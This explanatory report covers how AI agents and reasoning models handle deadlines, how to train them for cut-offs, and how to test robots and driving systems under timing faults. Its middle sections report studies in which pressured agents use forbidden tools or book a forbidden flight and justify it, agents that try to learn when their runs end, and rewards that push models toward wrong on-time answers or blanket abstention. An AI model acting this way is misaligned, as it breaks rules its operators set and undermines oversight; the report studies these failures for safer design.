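| Increase in running time when the request was 16 times as long | 12.1 times | 5.0 times | 1.9 times |
| Typical error in predicting a task's running time | Factor of 2.9 | Factor of 3.8 | Factor of 2.6 |

Astra kept time best, but it still ran over in a third of its runs, usually by a small amount on the shortest requests. That would be too often for a hard deadline. The test was somewhat unfair in this respect, because agents were told to work for the full period, not to finish before it ended. Each agent also ran each task only once per requested duration, with a single wording.

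An agent can finish on time without using the time well. In 14 of the 158 Astra runs that the researchers could classify, the agent appeared to finish its work and then slept. For nearly two thirds of the tasks, the score was the same at the longest requested time as at the shortest, and it improved for only about a quarter. But stopping early greatly lowers the score on some tasks. On one computer-use task, Fable scored 36% with 15 minutes and 100% with an hour.

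Most of the predictions were too high, so a deadline gate that relied on them would often substitute a faster planner unnecessarily. About a third of Astra's and Fable's predictions were not too high, and those could let a late call through.

The agents judged elapsed time fairly accurately in retrospect when their records contained timestamps. With these and other clues to the time removed, Sol's typical error rose from a factor of 1.07 to 5.38, and the other two agents' errors reached a factor of about 2.6, so the agents were evidently reading the time from their records. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko warn that control over time can be misused. They cite an investigation of agents that tried to find out when their runs would end. These agents are believed to be from OpenAI's internal runs.

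### Showing an agent the time

Telling an agent how much time remains can help it considerably. In *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues*, Sehgal, Guntuku and Ungar (2026) had pairs of agents negotiate a job offer in 4, 5 or 6 minutes. Each message used as much time as it would take to say aloud. Pairs of GPT-5.1 agents reached a deal in 4% of negotiations when they were told the time limit only at the start, and in 32% when every message also included the remaining time. The offers were about equally good in both cases, but the agents accepted them much more often when they knew how much time remained.

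With a limit of 5 to 9 messages instead of a time limit, the same model reached a deal at least 98% of the time, so poor negotiating skill did not cause the agents' failures under the time limit. A step limit is therefore easier for an agent to follow, but it ensures that the agent meets a real deadline only if each step has a known maximum duration.

The best way to present the time varied between models. For GPT-5.1, a repeated reminder to act with urgency and instructions to estimate the remaining time each worked better than a countdown. The estimation instructions helped GPT-4.1 less than the countdown did and didn't help GPT-5-mini at all. Only five of ten model configurations showed a statistically clear benefit from the countdown, partly because several hardly ever reached a deal under any condition. In a second, harder negotiation, GPT-5.1 reached almost no deals even with the countdown.

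Reasoning can use up the time available. When told the time limit only once, Qwen3-8B reached a deal in 31% of negotiations with reasoning off and in none with reasoning on. With reasoning on, it produced about 2,500 reasoning tokens per message, which left time for only a few messages.

An agent also has to judge whether its information is still current. In *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind*, Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2025) tested this with conversations in which a user asks about something the agent looked up earlier, such as a share price or a published rule. The agent can answer from the old result or repeat the lookup. The researchers varied the time since the first lookup and asked people which choice they preferred.

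Without timestamps, the 18 models agreed with people little more often than chance (50%). With timestamps, no model agreed with people more than 65% of the time. Many models just looked things up more often, including facts that had not changed. The Qwen3 models mentioned a timestamp in fewer than 4% of their reasoning traces. More detailed instructions helped a few advanced reasoning models but not most others. Training worked much better, at least on small models.

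These models are older than the ones in *AgentTime*, so newer ones may do better. Even so, ordinary software should track the time. It can attach the remaining time to each message, reject expired data and stop the agent at the cut-off, regardless of the agent's own estimate.

### Breaking rules under pressure

A deadline might also lead an agent to break a safety rule to finish. Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues (2025) studied this in *PropensityBench* by giving agents a safe tool and a forbidden one for the same task. The instructions described the harm the forbidden tool would do. The safe tool always returned an error, so an agent could only keep trying, give up or break the rule. Across 12 models, agents used the forbidden tool in an average of 18.6% of runs without pressure and 46.9% with increasing pressure.

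Models differed widely. OpenAI's o3 rose from 2% to 11%, while Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from 37% to 79%. When asked directly, the models almost always said the forbidden tool was not allowed, so testing whether they knew the rules would not have revealed the problem.

The averages combine six kinds of pressure, including time, financial losses, scarce resources and threats to replace the agent. All six increased the use of forbidden tools. But the time condition mixed approaching deadlines with warnings about the consequences of delay and closer monitoring, so the increase does not measure the effect of a deadline alone.

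Agents under pressure also had many more chances to break the rule. Their runs could last up to 156 turns, compared with 12 for runs without pressure, and a single use of the forbidden tool counted as a violation. An agent with a 3% chance of using the tool in each of 13 rounds, regardless of the messages, would use it at least once in 33% of runs. Many violations came directly after a pressure message, which suggests that the messages mattered, but each message also started a new round. A comparison with neutral reminders would separate the effect of pressure from the effect of extra rounds.

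Jiang and Tang (2026), in *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure*, give an example that is closer to a real deadline. An agent has to get a traveller to Tokyo by 09:00 without booking a flight. It finds that the fastest train would arrive five hours late, then books a flight as an exception. Without the emphasis on urgency, the agent reports that no permitted route is available.

In Jiang and Tang's wider tests, the share of safety rules that GPT-4o followed fell from 71% under low pressure to 55% under high pressure, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's fell from 69% to 47%. GPT-4o completed more tasks under high pressure but Gemini completed fewer, so breaking more rules did not always mean completing more tasks. Jiang and Tang argue that stronger reasoning makes the problem worse because capable models write better excuses. Their figures support this only partly. GPT-4o's share fell further than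 the smaller models' did, but under high pressure it still followed more rules than Qwen3 or Llama did under low pressure.

Asking the agents to review their own plans made almost no difference. Hiding signs of urgency from the agent's planning component raised Gemini's compliance under high pressure from 47% to 56%, but raised GPT-4o's by less than two percentage points. The tests combined deadlines with other obstacles, and some tasks were impossible without breaking a rule.

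Other studies find similar behaviour under different kinds of pressure. In *When Helpful Agents Cause Financial Harm* (2026), rising financial targets led most models to break rules, while agents in a matched test with a steady target kept complying. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026) found that agents in a purchasing task openly justified their violations. There is fairly strong evidence that pressure can weaken compliance, but it is still unclear how much a deadline contributes.

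The urgent reminders that helped GPT-5.1 reach deals resemble the messages that accompanied rule-breaking in *PropensityBench*. Neither study measured both effects in the same agent. Until someone does, it seems more cautious for designers to use a plain countdown than a warning about the consequences of being late.

The system should also make forbidden actions impossible where it can, for example by withholding the login details they require. Having a second model check plans is a weaker safeguard. In preliminary tests by Jiang and Tang, such a check improved results by only 3.2%. The agent also needs a permitted way to report that it can't finish in time, because otherwise it can only keep trying and failing or break a rule.

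### Refusing harmful requests after a short trace

Cutting a reasoning trace short could also weaken a model's refusal of harmful requests, if the model needs time to recognise the harm. In *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026) tested this on four open-weight models by cutting traces at 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% of their length and generating eight answers from each. Even at 20%, the eight answers usually agreed on whether to refuse, and the researchers conclude that the outcome rarely changes after that point. A simple classifier could often predict whether the model would refuse from its internal state at the first token of the trace.

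An outcome reached early is not necessarily safe. On a deliberately difficult set of harmful requests, Qwen3-8B complied 87% of the time and GPT-OSS-20B 27%. GPT-OSS-20B also refused 45% of harmless requests, compared with 6% for Qwen3-8B.

Turning on reasoning changed the usual outcome for at most 30% of requests, and no model improved on both harmful and harmless requests. With reasoning on, three of the models tended to comply more with both kinds, while GPT-OSS tended to refuse more of both. Stopping a model before it reasons could therefore make it more or less cautious, depending on the model.

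*Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) found that, for some requests, reasoning traces whose opening sentences had similar meanings led to opposite outcomes. Engineers should therefore run each test several times with the same request and cut-off.

Reasoning seems to help more when the harmful aim is not obvious. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) scattered fragments of harmful requests through long texts, so a model had to combine them to recognise the aim. More reasoning effort led to more refusals, though some unsafe answers remained. A tight thinking budget is therefore probably riskier for an agent that reads long documents than for one that receives short, direct requests.

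## Training language models to answer within a deadline

The models in the previous section handled early stops unevenly, which is unsurprising because developers had mostly trained them on finished reasoning. Since 2025, several groups have trained models specifically to handle being cut off.

### Why rewarding the final answer is not enough

Developers usually use reinforcement learning to teach language models to reason. The model attempts a question, a program scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. In a common version, GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), the model attempts each question several times, and training compares each attempt's score with the group's average. An attempt usually scores 1 if its final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. An attempt that reaches the right answer after 1,000 tokens scores the same as one that takes 8,000,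 so training does little to encourage the model to have an answer ready early.

Li, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Engagement Process*, trained two versions of Qwen3-8B on difficult mathematics problems that each came with a requested token budget. The first version earned a point for any right answer, and the second only for a right answer within the budget. When the budget was 1,000 tokens, the first version gave a right answer 79% of the time, but did so within the budget only 28% of the time. The second gave a right answer within the budget 73% of the time, and its overall accuracy was only two percentage points lower than the first's.

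The same study trained a much simpler agent to choose among five levels of thinking, where slower levels were more accurate. When thinking took no time during training, the agent learned to choose the slowest level in 94% of cases. It then missed 79% of its deadlines in a test where thinking did take time. An agent that trained with realistic thinking times missed none.

Ordinary training, which rewards only correct answers, can make a model worse at meeting deadlines. In *Timely Machine*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) first trained an 8-billion-parameter model on examples of reasoning within a time limit. The model then finished 47% of problems from the AIME mathematics competition within a tight limit. Further training lowered this to 33% when it rewarded only correctness, and raised it to 53% when it also rewarded punctuality. The percentages suggest a test of 30 problems, so the gain from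 47% to 53% amounts to about two problems.

These models are given their limit in advance, like a contract algorithm. A model that may be cut off unexpectedly needs a different kind of training.

### AnytimeReasoner: a reward at every cut

Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Anytime Reasoning via Budget Relative Policy Optimization*, developed such a method, called AnytimeReasoner. For each question, training goes through these steps:

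1. The model writes eight reasoning traces of up to 8,000 tokens each.
2. Software cuts every trace at 2,000, 4,000, 6,000 and 8,000 tokens. At each cut it closes the trace and adds the words "Final Answer".
3. The model writes four short answers from each cut trace, which Qi and colleagues call summaries. Each can be at most 128 tokens long.
4. A program checks every summary and averages the four scores for each cut.
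5. Training reinforces the reasoning that led to good scores and, separately, the summaries that were right.

The short limit on summaries leaves models little room to keep reasoning in their answers, the leakage described in the previous section. If a model generates 100 tokens a second, a designer would have to reserve about 1.3 seconds for the answer.

The method maximises

J = average over questions and traces of [P₁r₁ + P₂r₂ + … + P_m r_m]

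where r₁ is the score of the summaries at the first cut, P₁ is that cut's weight, and m is the number of cuts. If the weights match the probabilities of a cut-off at each point, J is the accuracy the system can expect when it is stopped. Ordinary training is the special case in which the last cut has all the weight. The idea is the same as in *Impatient DNNs*, which weights a perception network's exits by how likely the cut-off is to come at each of them.

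One network does both the reasoning and the summarising, but training weights the four token budgets separately for each job. The reasoning can be trained mainly for long budgets, while the summaries are always trained equally on all four. If both used the same weights, a designer who expected mostly late cut-offs would get a model with little practice at answering from a 2,000-token trace.

### A worked reward

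Suppose the model writes three traces for one question, and all four summaries agree at every cut:

| Trace | 2,000 tokens | 4,000 | 6,000 | 8,000 | Ordinary reward | Reward with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Wrong | Right | Right | Right | 1 | 0.75 |
| B | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Right | 1 | 0.25 |
| C | Wrong | Right | Right | Wrong | 0 | 0.5 |

Ordinary training treats A and B as equally good. With equal weights, A scores three times as much as B, and even C scores more than B. That is reasonable if the cut-off is equally likely to come at any of the four points, since C would have the right answer at two of them.

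The method also assigns credit to each part of a trace. The credit for a stretch of tokens is the sum of the rewards at later cuts minus an expected reward. The expected reward combines the trace's earlier scores, with recent ones counting more, and the average for all traces on the same question. If each step back halves a score's influence, the last 2,000 tokens get a credit of about 0.05 in A, 0.21 in B and −0.20 in C. A already had the right answer, B reached it in this stretch, and C moved away from it. Training therefore discourages the reasoning that made C's answer worse, although it can't ensure that answers to a new question never get worse as reasoning continues.

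### What AnytimeReasoner gained

Qi and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 on about 40,000 mathematics problems. This took roughly 30 hours on eight GPUs, less than 10% more computation than GRPO. The table gives averages over five sets of mathematics problems:

| Training | Accuracy at 8,000 tokens | Average accuracy over 32 budgets up to 8,000 |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 45.6% | 39.8% |
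| GRPO | 50.7% | 43.0% |
| AnytimeReasoner, all weight on 8,000 tokens | 52.7% | 44.9% |
| AnytimeReasoner, equal weights | 52.5% | 46.0% |

AnytimeReasoner with equal weights beat GRPO by 3.0 percentage points on average over the budgets. A version that rewarded the reasoning only at 8,000 tokens beat GRPO by 1.9 points, so rewarding early reasoning added only 1.1. That version still practised summarising reasoning that had been cut off and used the more precise method of assigning credit. Practice at answering from unfinished reasoning may therefore be the more valuable part. A 7-billion-parameter model also improved, by up to about 5 points.

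Qi and colleagues argue that training for all budgets should also help full-length answers, because an ideal summariser never does worse on average with a longer trace. Average accuracy over the budgets is then a lower limit on full-length accuracy. But with equal weights on four cuts, full-length accuracy could be up to four times that limit, so raising the limit does not necessarily raise the accuracy. The measured results are better evidence, and they show no loss of full-length accuracy compared with GRPO.

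A simpler method uses no reward. Silvestri and Cetin (2026), in *Learning from Partial Chain-of-Thought via Truncated-Reasoning Self-Distillation*, let a frozen copy of a model finish its reasoning, then train the model to give the same answer from a trace cut off at a random point. With 256 reasoning tokens, Qwen3-4B's accuracy on school-level word problems rose from 55% to 86%. On one harder set, its accuracy with 8,192 tokens fell from 34% to 24%, so early answers can improve while later ones get worse. *Budget Internalization* (2026) describes a similar trade-off for reinforcement learning with one fixed budget. Because the model is trained on the frozen copy's answers whether they are right or wrong, it can also learn to repeat its own mistakes sooner.

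### Real-Time Reasoning Gym and AgileThinker

*Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments* (Wen, Ye and colleagues, 2025) introduces three games that, unlike a mathematics problem, keep changing while the model thinks. In Freeway the agent crosses lanes of traffic, in Snake it collects food that soon disappears, and in Overcooked it cooks with a partner. The games advance one step for every 4,000 to 32,000 tokens the agent generates. If the agent has not chosen an action by then, it keeps moving in its last direction in Freeway and Snake, and stays idle in Overcooked.

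Their own agent, AgileThinker, runs two language models at once. One reasons at length about a plan. Near the end of each game step, the other reads the latest state of the game and the unfinished plan, then chooses an action. The researchers compared it with a fast model that acted at every step and a slow reasoning model that acted only when it had a complete plan. These are average scores over the three games at medium difficulty, where 1 is the best score observed:

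| Tokens per game step | Fast model alone | Slow model alone | AgileThinker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 0.39 | 0.92 | 0.89 |
| 16,000 | 0.39 | 0.77 | 0.88 |
| 8,000 | 0.39 | 0.11 | 0.77 |
| 4,000 | 0.39 | 0.05 | 0.58 |

Cutting the slow model's reasoning short at every step and forcing an action gave an average score of 0.01, worse than either model alone. Most of the forced actions were to do nothing.

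AgileThinker resembles the designs that keep a language model off the fast path, but its fast part is a language model too, and nobody has verified that its actions are safe. AgileThinker is also slow for driving. In a test that measured real time instead of counting tokens, each game step lasted six minutes.

The fast part can be much quicker. *Finding the Time to Think* (Muppidi, Darwish et al., 2026) describes an agent built around a search program that contains a neural network. Without any search, this network chooses an action in about two milliseconds, so it controls the game while the full search runs in the background. Pac-Man, Tetris and Snake therefore always receive a chosen action. The search accounts for the moves the network will make in the meantime, so the plan fits the situation in which it will take effect. A second network learns how long each search should last, from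 one to four frames of the game. Across five games, this agent did better than with any fixed planning time.

### Training in a world that moves on

AgileThinker combines existing models without retraining them. In *Learning to Reason in Real-Time*, Schneider, Schneider and colleagues (2026) instead train a single model to decide when to think and when to act. Their method, which they call real-time reasoning training, changes ordinary training in three ways.

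First, the game continues while the model reasons. If the model hasn't produced an action by the next update, the game applies a null action. Second, each new state of the game enters the model's context in the middle of its reasoning, so the model can revise its plan when a car approaches. Third, the time pressure rises gradually. At the start of training, the game updates once every 1,600 tokens. The interval shrinks by the same proportion every 40 training steps until it reaches its target after 640 steps. For a target of 50 tokens, each reduction is about 20%, and the interval halfway through training is 283 tokens.

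The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on versions of Frogger, in which a frog crosses a busy road, and Snake. They tested it on three familiar tasks per game, with new starting positions, and on one new task. The table for Snake adds the three changes one at a time. The scores are shares of the maximum reward, and the column headings give the number of tokens between updates:

| Training | Familiar, 200 | Familiar, 100 | Familiar, 50 | New, 200 | New, 100 | New, 50 |
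|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game waits for the model | 0.16 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.17 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| + game moves on | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.52 |
| + new states enter the reasoning | 0.94 | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| + time pressure rises gradually | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.73 | 0.60 |

Letting the game move on gave the largest gain at almost every setting. New observations helped most at 200 tokens on familiar tasks, perhaps because the model had enough time to use them. On the new task at 50 tokens, the last two changes together added only 0.08. The gain measured for each change might have been different if the changes had been added in another order.

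The study compared the method with four alternatives. This table shows how much of its reward each method lost, averaged over both games, when the interval fell from 400 tokens to 50:

| Method | How the model acts | Loss on familiar tasks | Loss on new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reasoning training | It decides when to think and when to act | 18% | 31% |
| Training with forced actions | It must act before every update | 43% | 54% |
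| AgileThinker | A fast and a slow process run together | 60% | 52% |
| Ordinary reasoning training | It acts after finishing its reasoning | At least 97% | At least 97% |
| Training without reasoning | It acts at once | Little change, but low scores throughout | Little change, but low scores throughout |

The comparison is somewhat unfair to AgileThinker, whose original tests used much larger models and at least 4,000 tokens per step. The results cover only simple games and one small model, with time measured in tokens. The gradual schedule also requires control over the speed of the world, so training for a real car or robot would have to begin in simulation.

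### Robots and agents that train with delays

A similar problem arises when a large model controls a robot's movements. Vision-language-action models take camera images and an instruction and produce a short sequence of movements. *Understanding Asynchronous Inference Methods for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) explains that the robot carries out the rest of its previous sequence while the model computes the next one. If the model takes 200 milliseconds and the robot carries out one step of the sequence every 20 milliseconds, the new sequence is ten steps out of date when it begins.

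Several methods train the model with such delays. *Asynchronous Robot Policies* (2026) mixes older observations into training and tells the model how old they are. Recordings show what happened after the model would have made its prediction, and *DEFLECT* (2026) uses them to teach the model to prefer movements that suit the later scene. At the longest delay, this raised the success rate on one benchmark by 22.7 percentage points over a robot model without such training, and on another by 4.2 points over an existing delay-aware method.

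*DelayOPSD* (2026) found that expert demonstrations may hide the effects of delay. On these demonstrations, a model chose similar movements from old and current images, but on its own delayed runs the choices differed greatly, especially in runs that failed. Training on the model's own runs raised success from 70.2% to 78.7% with a ten-step delay, and from 46% to 62% on a real robot. These methods make late movements more suitable but don't ensure that the old sequence is safe to continue, so the system still has to check it.

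Agents can also learn when to interrupt themselves. In another test by Li and colleagues, a simulated patrol agent had to respond to alarms at distant checkpoints. An agent that could abandon its current task at any moment responded to 91% of the alarms in time, compared with 52% for one that had to finish its task first. That agent was a simple program in a toy environment, and the evidence for language models comes mainly from evaluation. *When Users Change Their Mind* (2026) tested six strong models on web tasks and found that they often kept working from old assumptions after the user had changed the request.

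### Higher average scores can hide more harmful errors

AnytimeReasoner and real-time reasoning training both reward average task success, so they treat all wrong answers alike. In the triage example, a model trained for correctness would put the man with abdominal pain in level 3, his most probable category, even though reporting level 2 or handing over to a nurse would have a lower expected loss. AnytimeReasoner also gives no credit for answering "not finished", so its models score best by guessing whenever they are cut off.

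Training can increase on-time answers more than correct ones, as Ma and colleagues' results show. Their reward is zero for a late answer, a fixed amount for a wrong answer on time, and more for a right one. Under the tight limit on AIME, training raised the share of problems answered wrongly on time from 3% to 20%, but the share answered correctly only from 27% to 33%. If a wrong answer scored −9, a right one scored 1, and a late one scored 0 because it led to a harmless fallback, the average score would have fallen from −0.03 to −1.47. The numbers are small, and wrong answers on time did not become more common in the other two sets of problems, but a system could still become much less safe while its on-time rate improves.

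The same reward is larger for right answers that use more of the available time, up to the limit, and drops to zero after it. A model that has learned to finish just before the limit will sometimes be late on a computer with variable running times.

In the real-time games, a late answer can be fatal. In Frogger, the null action leaves the frog standing in traffic. On the new Frogger task at 50 tokens per update, Schneider and colleagues' model lost 19.0% of its games because it failed to act in time and 11.7% because it made a bad move. In the basic crossing task, a collision earns zero, the same as never getting across, so the reward gives the model no reason to wait safely rather than make a risky move.

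### A reward based on delivered value

A designer could instead reward the gain over the fallback at every possible cut-off. This proposal is an inference from the rule for delivered value in the requirements section, and none of these studies tested it. The reward would be

reward = P₁(v₁ − f₁) + P₂(v₂ − f₂) + … + P_m(v_m − f_m)

where v₁ is the value of the action the system would carry out after the first cut-off, f₁ is the value of the fallback at that moment, and P₁ is the probability of that cut-off. A late or invalid answer triggers the fallback, so its gain is zero. The values have to include unequal error costs.

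In the laboratory example, accepting a good sample earns 1 point, accepting a bad one costs 9, and rejecting earns nothing. Suppose there are four equally likely cut-offs, and the model's reasoning by each one makes a sample 70%, 85%, 95% and 99% likely to be good:

| Policy | Average accuracy | Average gain over rejecting |
|---|---|---|
| Accept at every cut-off | 87% | −0.275 |
| Reject at the first two, accept at the last two | 60% | 0.35 |
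| Reject at every cut-off | 13% | 0 |

A reward for correctness favours accepting every time, which is worse than the fallback. The proposed reward favours rejecting until the evidence is strong enough.

Training should also use the same fallback as the finished system. If a car brakes when its plan is late, its simulator should brake too, and the reward should reflect the real downsides of braking, including the danger to the cars behind. If the simulator used a null action instead, the model would learn behaviour suited to a different system from the one being built.

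A model could also learn to give up while there is still time for a handover. *Knowing When to Quit* (Davidov, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) trains a small network to predict from a model's internal state whether the finished answer will be right. The model stops when this probability falls below the value of the fallback, on a scale where a right answer is worth 1 and a wrong one 0. On difficult mathematics problems, Phi-3 was right 16% of the time when it answered everything. When it answered only the most promising tenth, it was right 64% of the time, compared with 34% for the other methods of choosing. Those answers are worth 0.64 on average, less than the laboratory's fallback, which is worth 0.9. With a deadline, the small network would have to predict whether the answer will be both right and on time.

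### Always choosing the fallback

Training with the proposed reward may push a model towards rejecting every sample, including those it could judge correctly, because always rejecting earns zero and accepting everything earns less. The model could reject samples explicitly or by running late, since a late answer also triggers the fallback.

Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, prove that this can happen under certain conditions when a right answer earns 1, a wrong one costs a penalty and declining earns 0. Answering everything must lose points on average, and the decisions on different questions must share parameters. The push that training gives to the model's tendency to answer is then proportional to

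q × (1 − q)

where q is the probability of answering. The factor is 0.25 when q is 50% but about 0.01 when q is 1%, so a model that has almost stopped answering has little chance to learn to start again. Developers often add a penalty for moving too far from the original model, but its pull shrinks by the same factor. Meanwhile the average reward rises towards zero, which looks like progress. In tests with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, it stopped answering questions it could still solve within ten training steps.

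GRPO can also cause the opposite mistake, because it divides rewards by their spread within each group. If only one of eight attempts gives an answer, the division makes a right answer count as +2.65 and a wrong one as −2.65, whether the penalty was 1 point or 9. The model then learns to answer when it is more than 50% confident, although the laboratory needs 90%.

A penalty for unnecessary fallbacks helps against the first problem. *Abstain-R1* (2026) found that, without one, a model declined many questions it could have answered, and that a stronger penalty worked better than a weak one. But the penalty also changes the threshold. If rejecting a good sample costs 1 point in training, accepting becomes worthwhile at

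p > 9/11

or about 82%, which is too low for a laboratory where rejection really costs nothing.

Che and colleagues propose a cleaner solution in which the model always gives an answer and a confidence. Training scores the confidence with a rule that gives the highest average score when the model reports its true probability of being right. Ordinary software then applies the threshold. In their tests, this increased the number of questions answered and improved accuracy and calibration. The method also suits a system with a deadline, because engineers can change the threshold without retraining the model when the fallback becomes more or less dangerous. However, they would have to train and check the confidence at every likely cut-off, not only on finished answers.

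Even with a well-designed reward, a model learns little from training about rare, disastrous errors. AnytimeReasoner's main training run produced about 320,000 traces, so an error that occurs once in 100,000 traces would appear only about three times. The software that checks each output against the permitted set therefore has to prevent such errors, however well the model is trained.

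## Testing behaviour at the cut-off

The software that checks a model's outputs can be slow or wrong, and so can the fallback behind it. To find these faults, engineers have to stop the system at many points and watch what it does. They can start in a simulator, but later tests need the finished hardware.

### Sweeping the cut-off

A cut-off sweep runs the same test case many times and stops the computation at a different time in each run. For the warehouse robot, engineers could test stopping the planner at 50-millisecond intervals from 0 to 900 milliseconds, which takes 19 runs per scene. They should record the action the system carries out, because a language model may write "brake" while the motors still follow an old command. For the robot, this is the command that reaches the wheels. In triage, it is the category on the screen and the alert a nurse receives. For an incident-response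 agent, engineers inspect the servers it changed.

Suppose a team has 900 recorded scenes with clear aisles and 100 with crowded ones. It counts the unsafe actions at five of the cut-offs:

| Cut-off | Unsafe in 900 clear scenes | Unsafe in 100 crowded scenes | Safe actions overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 ms | 9 | 2 | 98.9% |
| 300 ms | 7 | 3 | 99.0% |
| 500 ms | 6 | 29 | 96.5% |
| 700 ms | 4 | 4 | 99.2% |
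| 900 ms | 2 | 2 | 99.6% |

On average, 98.6% of the actions are safe, and the worst row is above 96%. But if the cut-off comes at 500 milliseconds in a crowded aisle, the robot acts unsafely 29% of the time. One possible cause is that the planner overwrites the stored braking command with a new route before it has checked the route for people. This would explain why earlier stops are safer, since the braking command is still there, and why later stops are safer, since the check has finished. The team should therefore report the worst cut-off and the worst group of scenes beside the average.

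A dangerous period of 40 milliseconds could fall between two steps of the sweep, so the team should also add cut-offs just before and after each time the program stores an answer or hands over control, and some at random times. In a sweep with hundreds of combinations, a few will look bad by chance, so the team should repeat those with new scenes.

The simulated world must also keep moving while the system computes. *RSLCPP* (2026), a simulation tool for robot software, processes events without advancing the simulated clock, so computation appears to take no time. To correct this, it can delay each message by a set time. Tests with motionless objects have a similar weakness, because a delay only makes the task take longer. *VLALagBench* (Wen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gave robots targets moving at 0.1 metres per second. A delay of 100 milliseconds lowered the success rate from 71.5% to 40.5%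 on one task but only from 86.5% to 74.0% on another. The success rate fell on some tasks because the robot acted on old images, and on others because it paused while the model computed.

### Injecting timing faults

The next tests make parts of the system late or unresponsive. Such faults have received too little attention, according to *Systemization of Knowledge* (2025), a review of fault tolerance in computer-controlled physical systems, which found much more research on wrong values than on wrong timing. For the robot, the tests could include these:

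| Fault | How to cause it | What should happen |
|---|---|---|
| Delayed sensor | Hold camera frames back, first with their original timestamps and then with new ones | The robot slows down or brakes once its data is too old |
| Stalled processor | Pause the planner, or fill the GPU with other work | The fallback starts at the cut-off |
| Lost connection | Drop messages to the wheels for one cycle, then for many | The wheels brake by themselves after a set time |
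| Stop during the switch | Kill the planner, then the monitor, at each step of the switch to the fallback | The wheels always have exactly one valid source of commands |

*AVFI* (2019), an early fault injector for driving software, delayed a neural network's commands by up to 2 seconds in simulation, and traffic violations per kilometre rose sharply. In *SWIFT* (2026), a simulated car kept its previous throttle, brake and steering settings while it waited for a new command. It succeeded on 52% of 660 route runs with a delay of 100 milliseconds, but on only six (0.9%) with a delay of one second. Its driving score fell from 75.6 at 100 milliseconds to 50.2 at 500 milliseconds and 11.3 at one second.

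Three delays are too few to show where the decline begins. Weng and Yun (2026) increased the delay in steps of 50 milliseconds and found a sudden drop at around 150. Their simulated car collided in most runs at 200 milliseconds. Engineers should also vary the delay within a run, since *Software-Hardware Co-optimization for Modular E2E AV Paradigm* found that driving performance depends on both the average delay and how steady it is. *Fast and Realistic Automated Scenario Simulations and Reporting* (2025) describes tests for a racing car's software in which engineers can set a separate delay for each data stream or repeat an old value for a chosen number of messages.

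Old data with a new timestamp is particularly hard to detect. *Temporal Misalignment Attacks against Multimodal Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2025) fed such laser scanner data to the driving software Autoware in simulation. The car lost track of its position, left its lane and hit kerbs and roadside objects. Data that is only slightly late is also worth testing. The test rig in *FaultGene* (2026) treats a sensor frame as missing if it is later than the perception model can tolerate. A frame just inside that limit still reaches the model, so it may do more harm than one that never arrives.

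A fault that does nothing on an empty road may cause a crash if it occurs a moment later. In an example from *ML-based Fault Injection for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019), the injector corrupts the throttle command only after the car's safety margin has shrunk from 20 metres to 2. The paper suggests that delayed perception could cause the same crash. Engineers should therefore inject some faults when the safety margin is smallest.

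Testers also need to check that the fault took effect as intended. In *Alpha*, Joy (2026) tested a simulated robot arm with requested sensor delays of 0.56, 1.02 and 1.5 seconds. The simulator had stored only 0.5 seconds of history, so the actual delay was 0.5 seconds in every test. The block moved 2.5 centimetres in that time, which the gripper could tolerate, so the good results don't show how the arm would perform with longer delays.

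Joy also corrupted the plans that a language model wrote for the arm. The software rejected the damaged plans and did nothing, which counted as failing the task. Doing nothing is the right response to an unusable plan if an idle arm is safe, so testers should count unfinished tasks separately from unsafe actions.

### Peak load on the deployed hardware

Engineers should then repeat the sweep and the faults on the computer the product will use, with every other program running. Timing the model alone can be misleading. Huang and colleagues tested a driving model that met a 1.2-second limit when they timed only its computation. On the vehicle, the median time from camera frame to finished plan was 1.5 seconds, and every plan was late. Another model missed the limit by 4 milliseconds.

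Ordinary benchmarks can hide such delays. *Overload* (2023) points out that researchers usually time object detectors on clean images and powerful GPUs, where the final step of removing duplicate boxes takes almost no time. The same step can matter a great deal on a small device. Testing only on typical frames isn't enough either. Pham and colleagues measured obstacle detection in two driving systems and found that 71% to 79% of frames took within 20 milliseconds of the median time, so more than a fifth fell outside that range.

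A good load test replays the busiest hour on record and then adds more work until the system starts to miss deadlines. It should run long enough for the processor to heat up, since many processors slow down when hot. If the model runs on a shared server, the test should also include requests from other users. In the load experiment by Barazandeh and colleagues, such requests raised the time to generate a thinking answer from 37 to 77 seconds.

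### Testing the fallback and how long it lasts

Yano and Azumi point out that when driving software misses a deadline, safety depends on the emergency manoeuvre that follows. Engineers should test the fallback by triggering it in every condition where the system might need it, including at full load and with the original fault still present.

The result may change the deadline. The warehouse robot has one second to plan if it can brake at 2 metres per second squared. If a heavy load and a wet floor reduce this to 1.2, the robot needs 1.67 metres to stop instead of 1, which leaves 0.67 seconds to plan. A cut-off at 900 milliseconds would then be too late.

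The safe state also has to last until help arrives, which may take longest when many machines stop at once, as in the San Francisco power cut. Suppose a stopped robot usually waits 5 minutes for a worker but has sometimes waited 40. The test should keep it stopped for more than 40 minutes on the steepest ramp with a nearly empty battery, then check that the brakes still hold. In triage, waiting may be harmful, so the test should check that a second person gets an alert if the nurse doesn't respond. A hospital that isolates a server needs to know how long its wards can work without that server.

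Engineers should also test how the system leaves the safe state. A robot that restarts after 40 minutes must discard its old route, because people and pallets will have moved.

### Inputs designed to cause overruns

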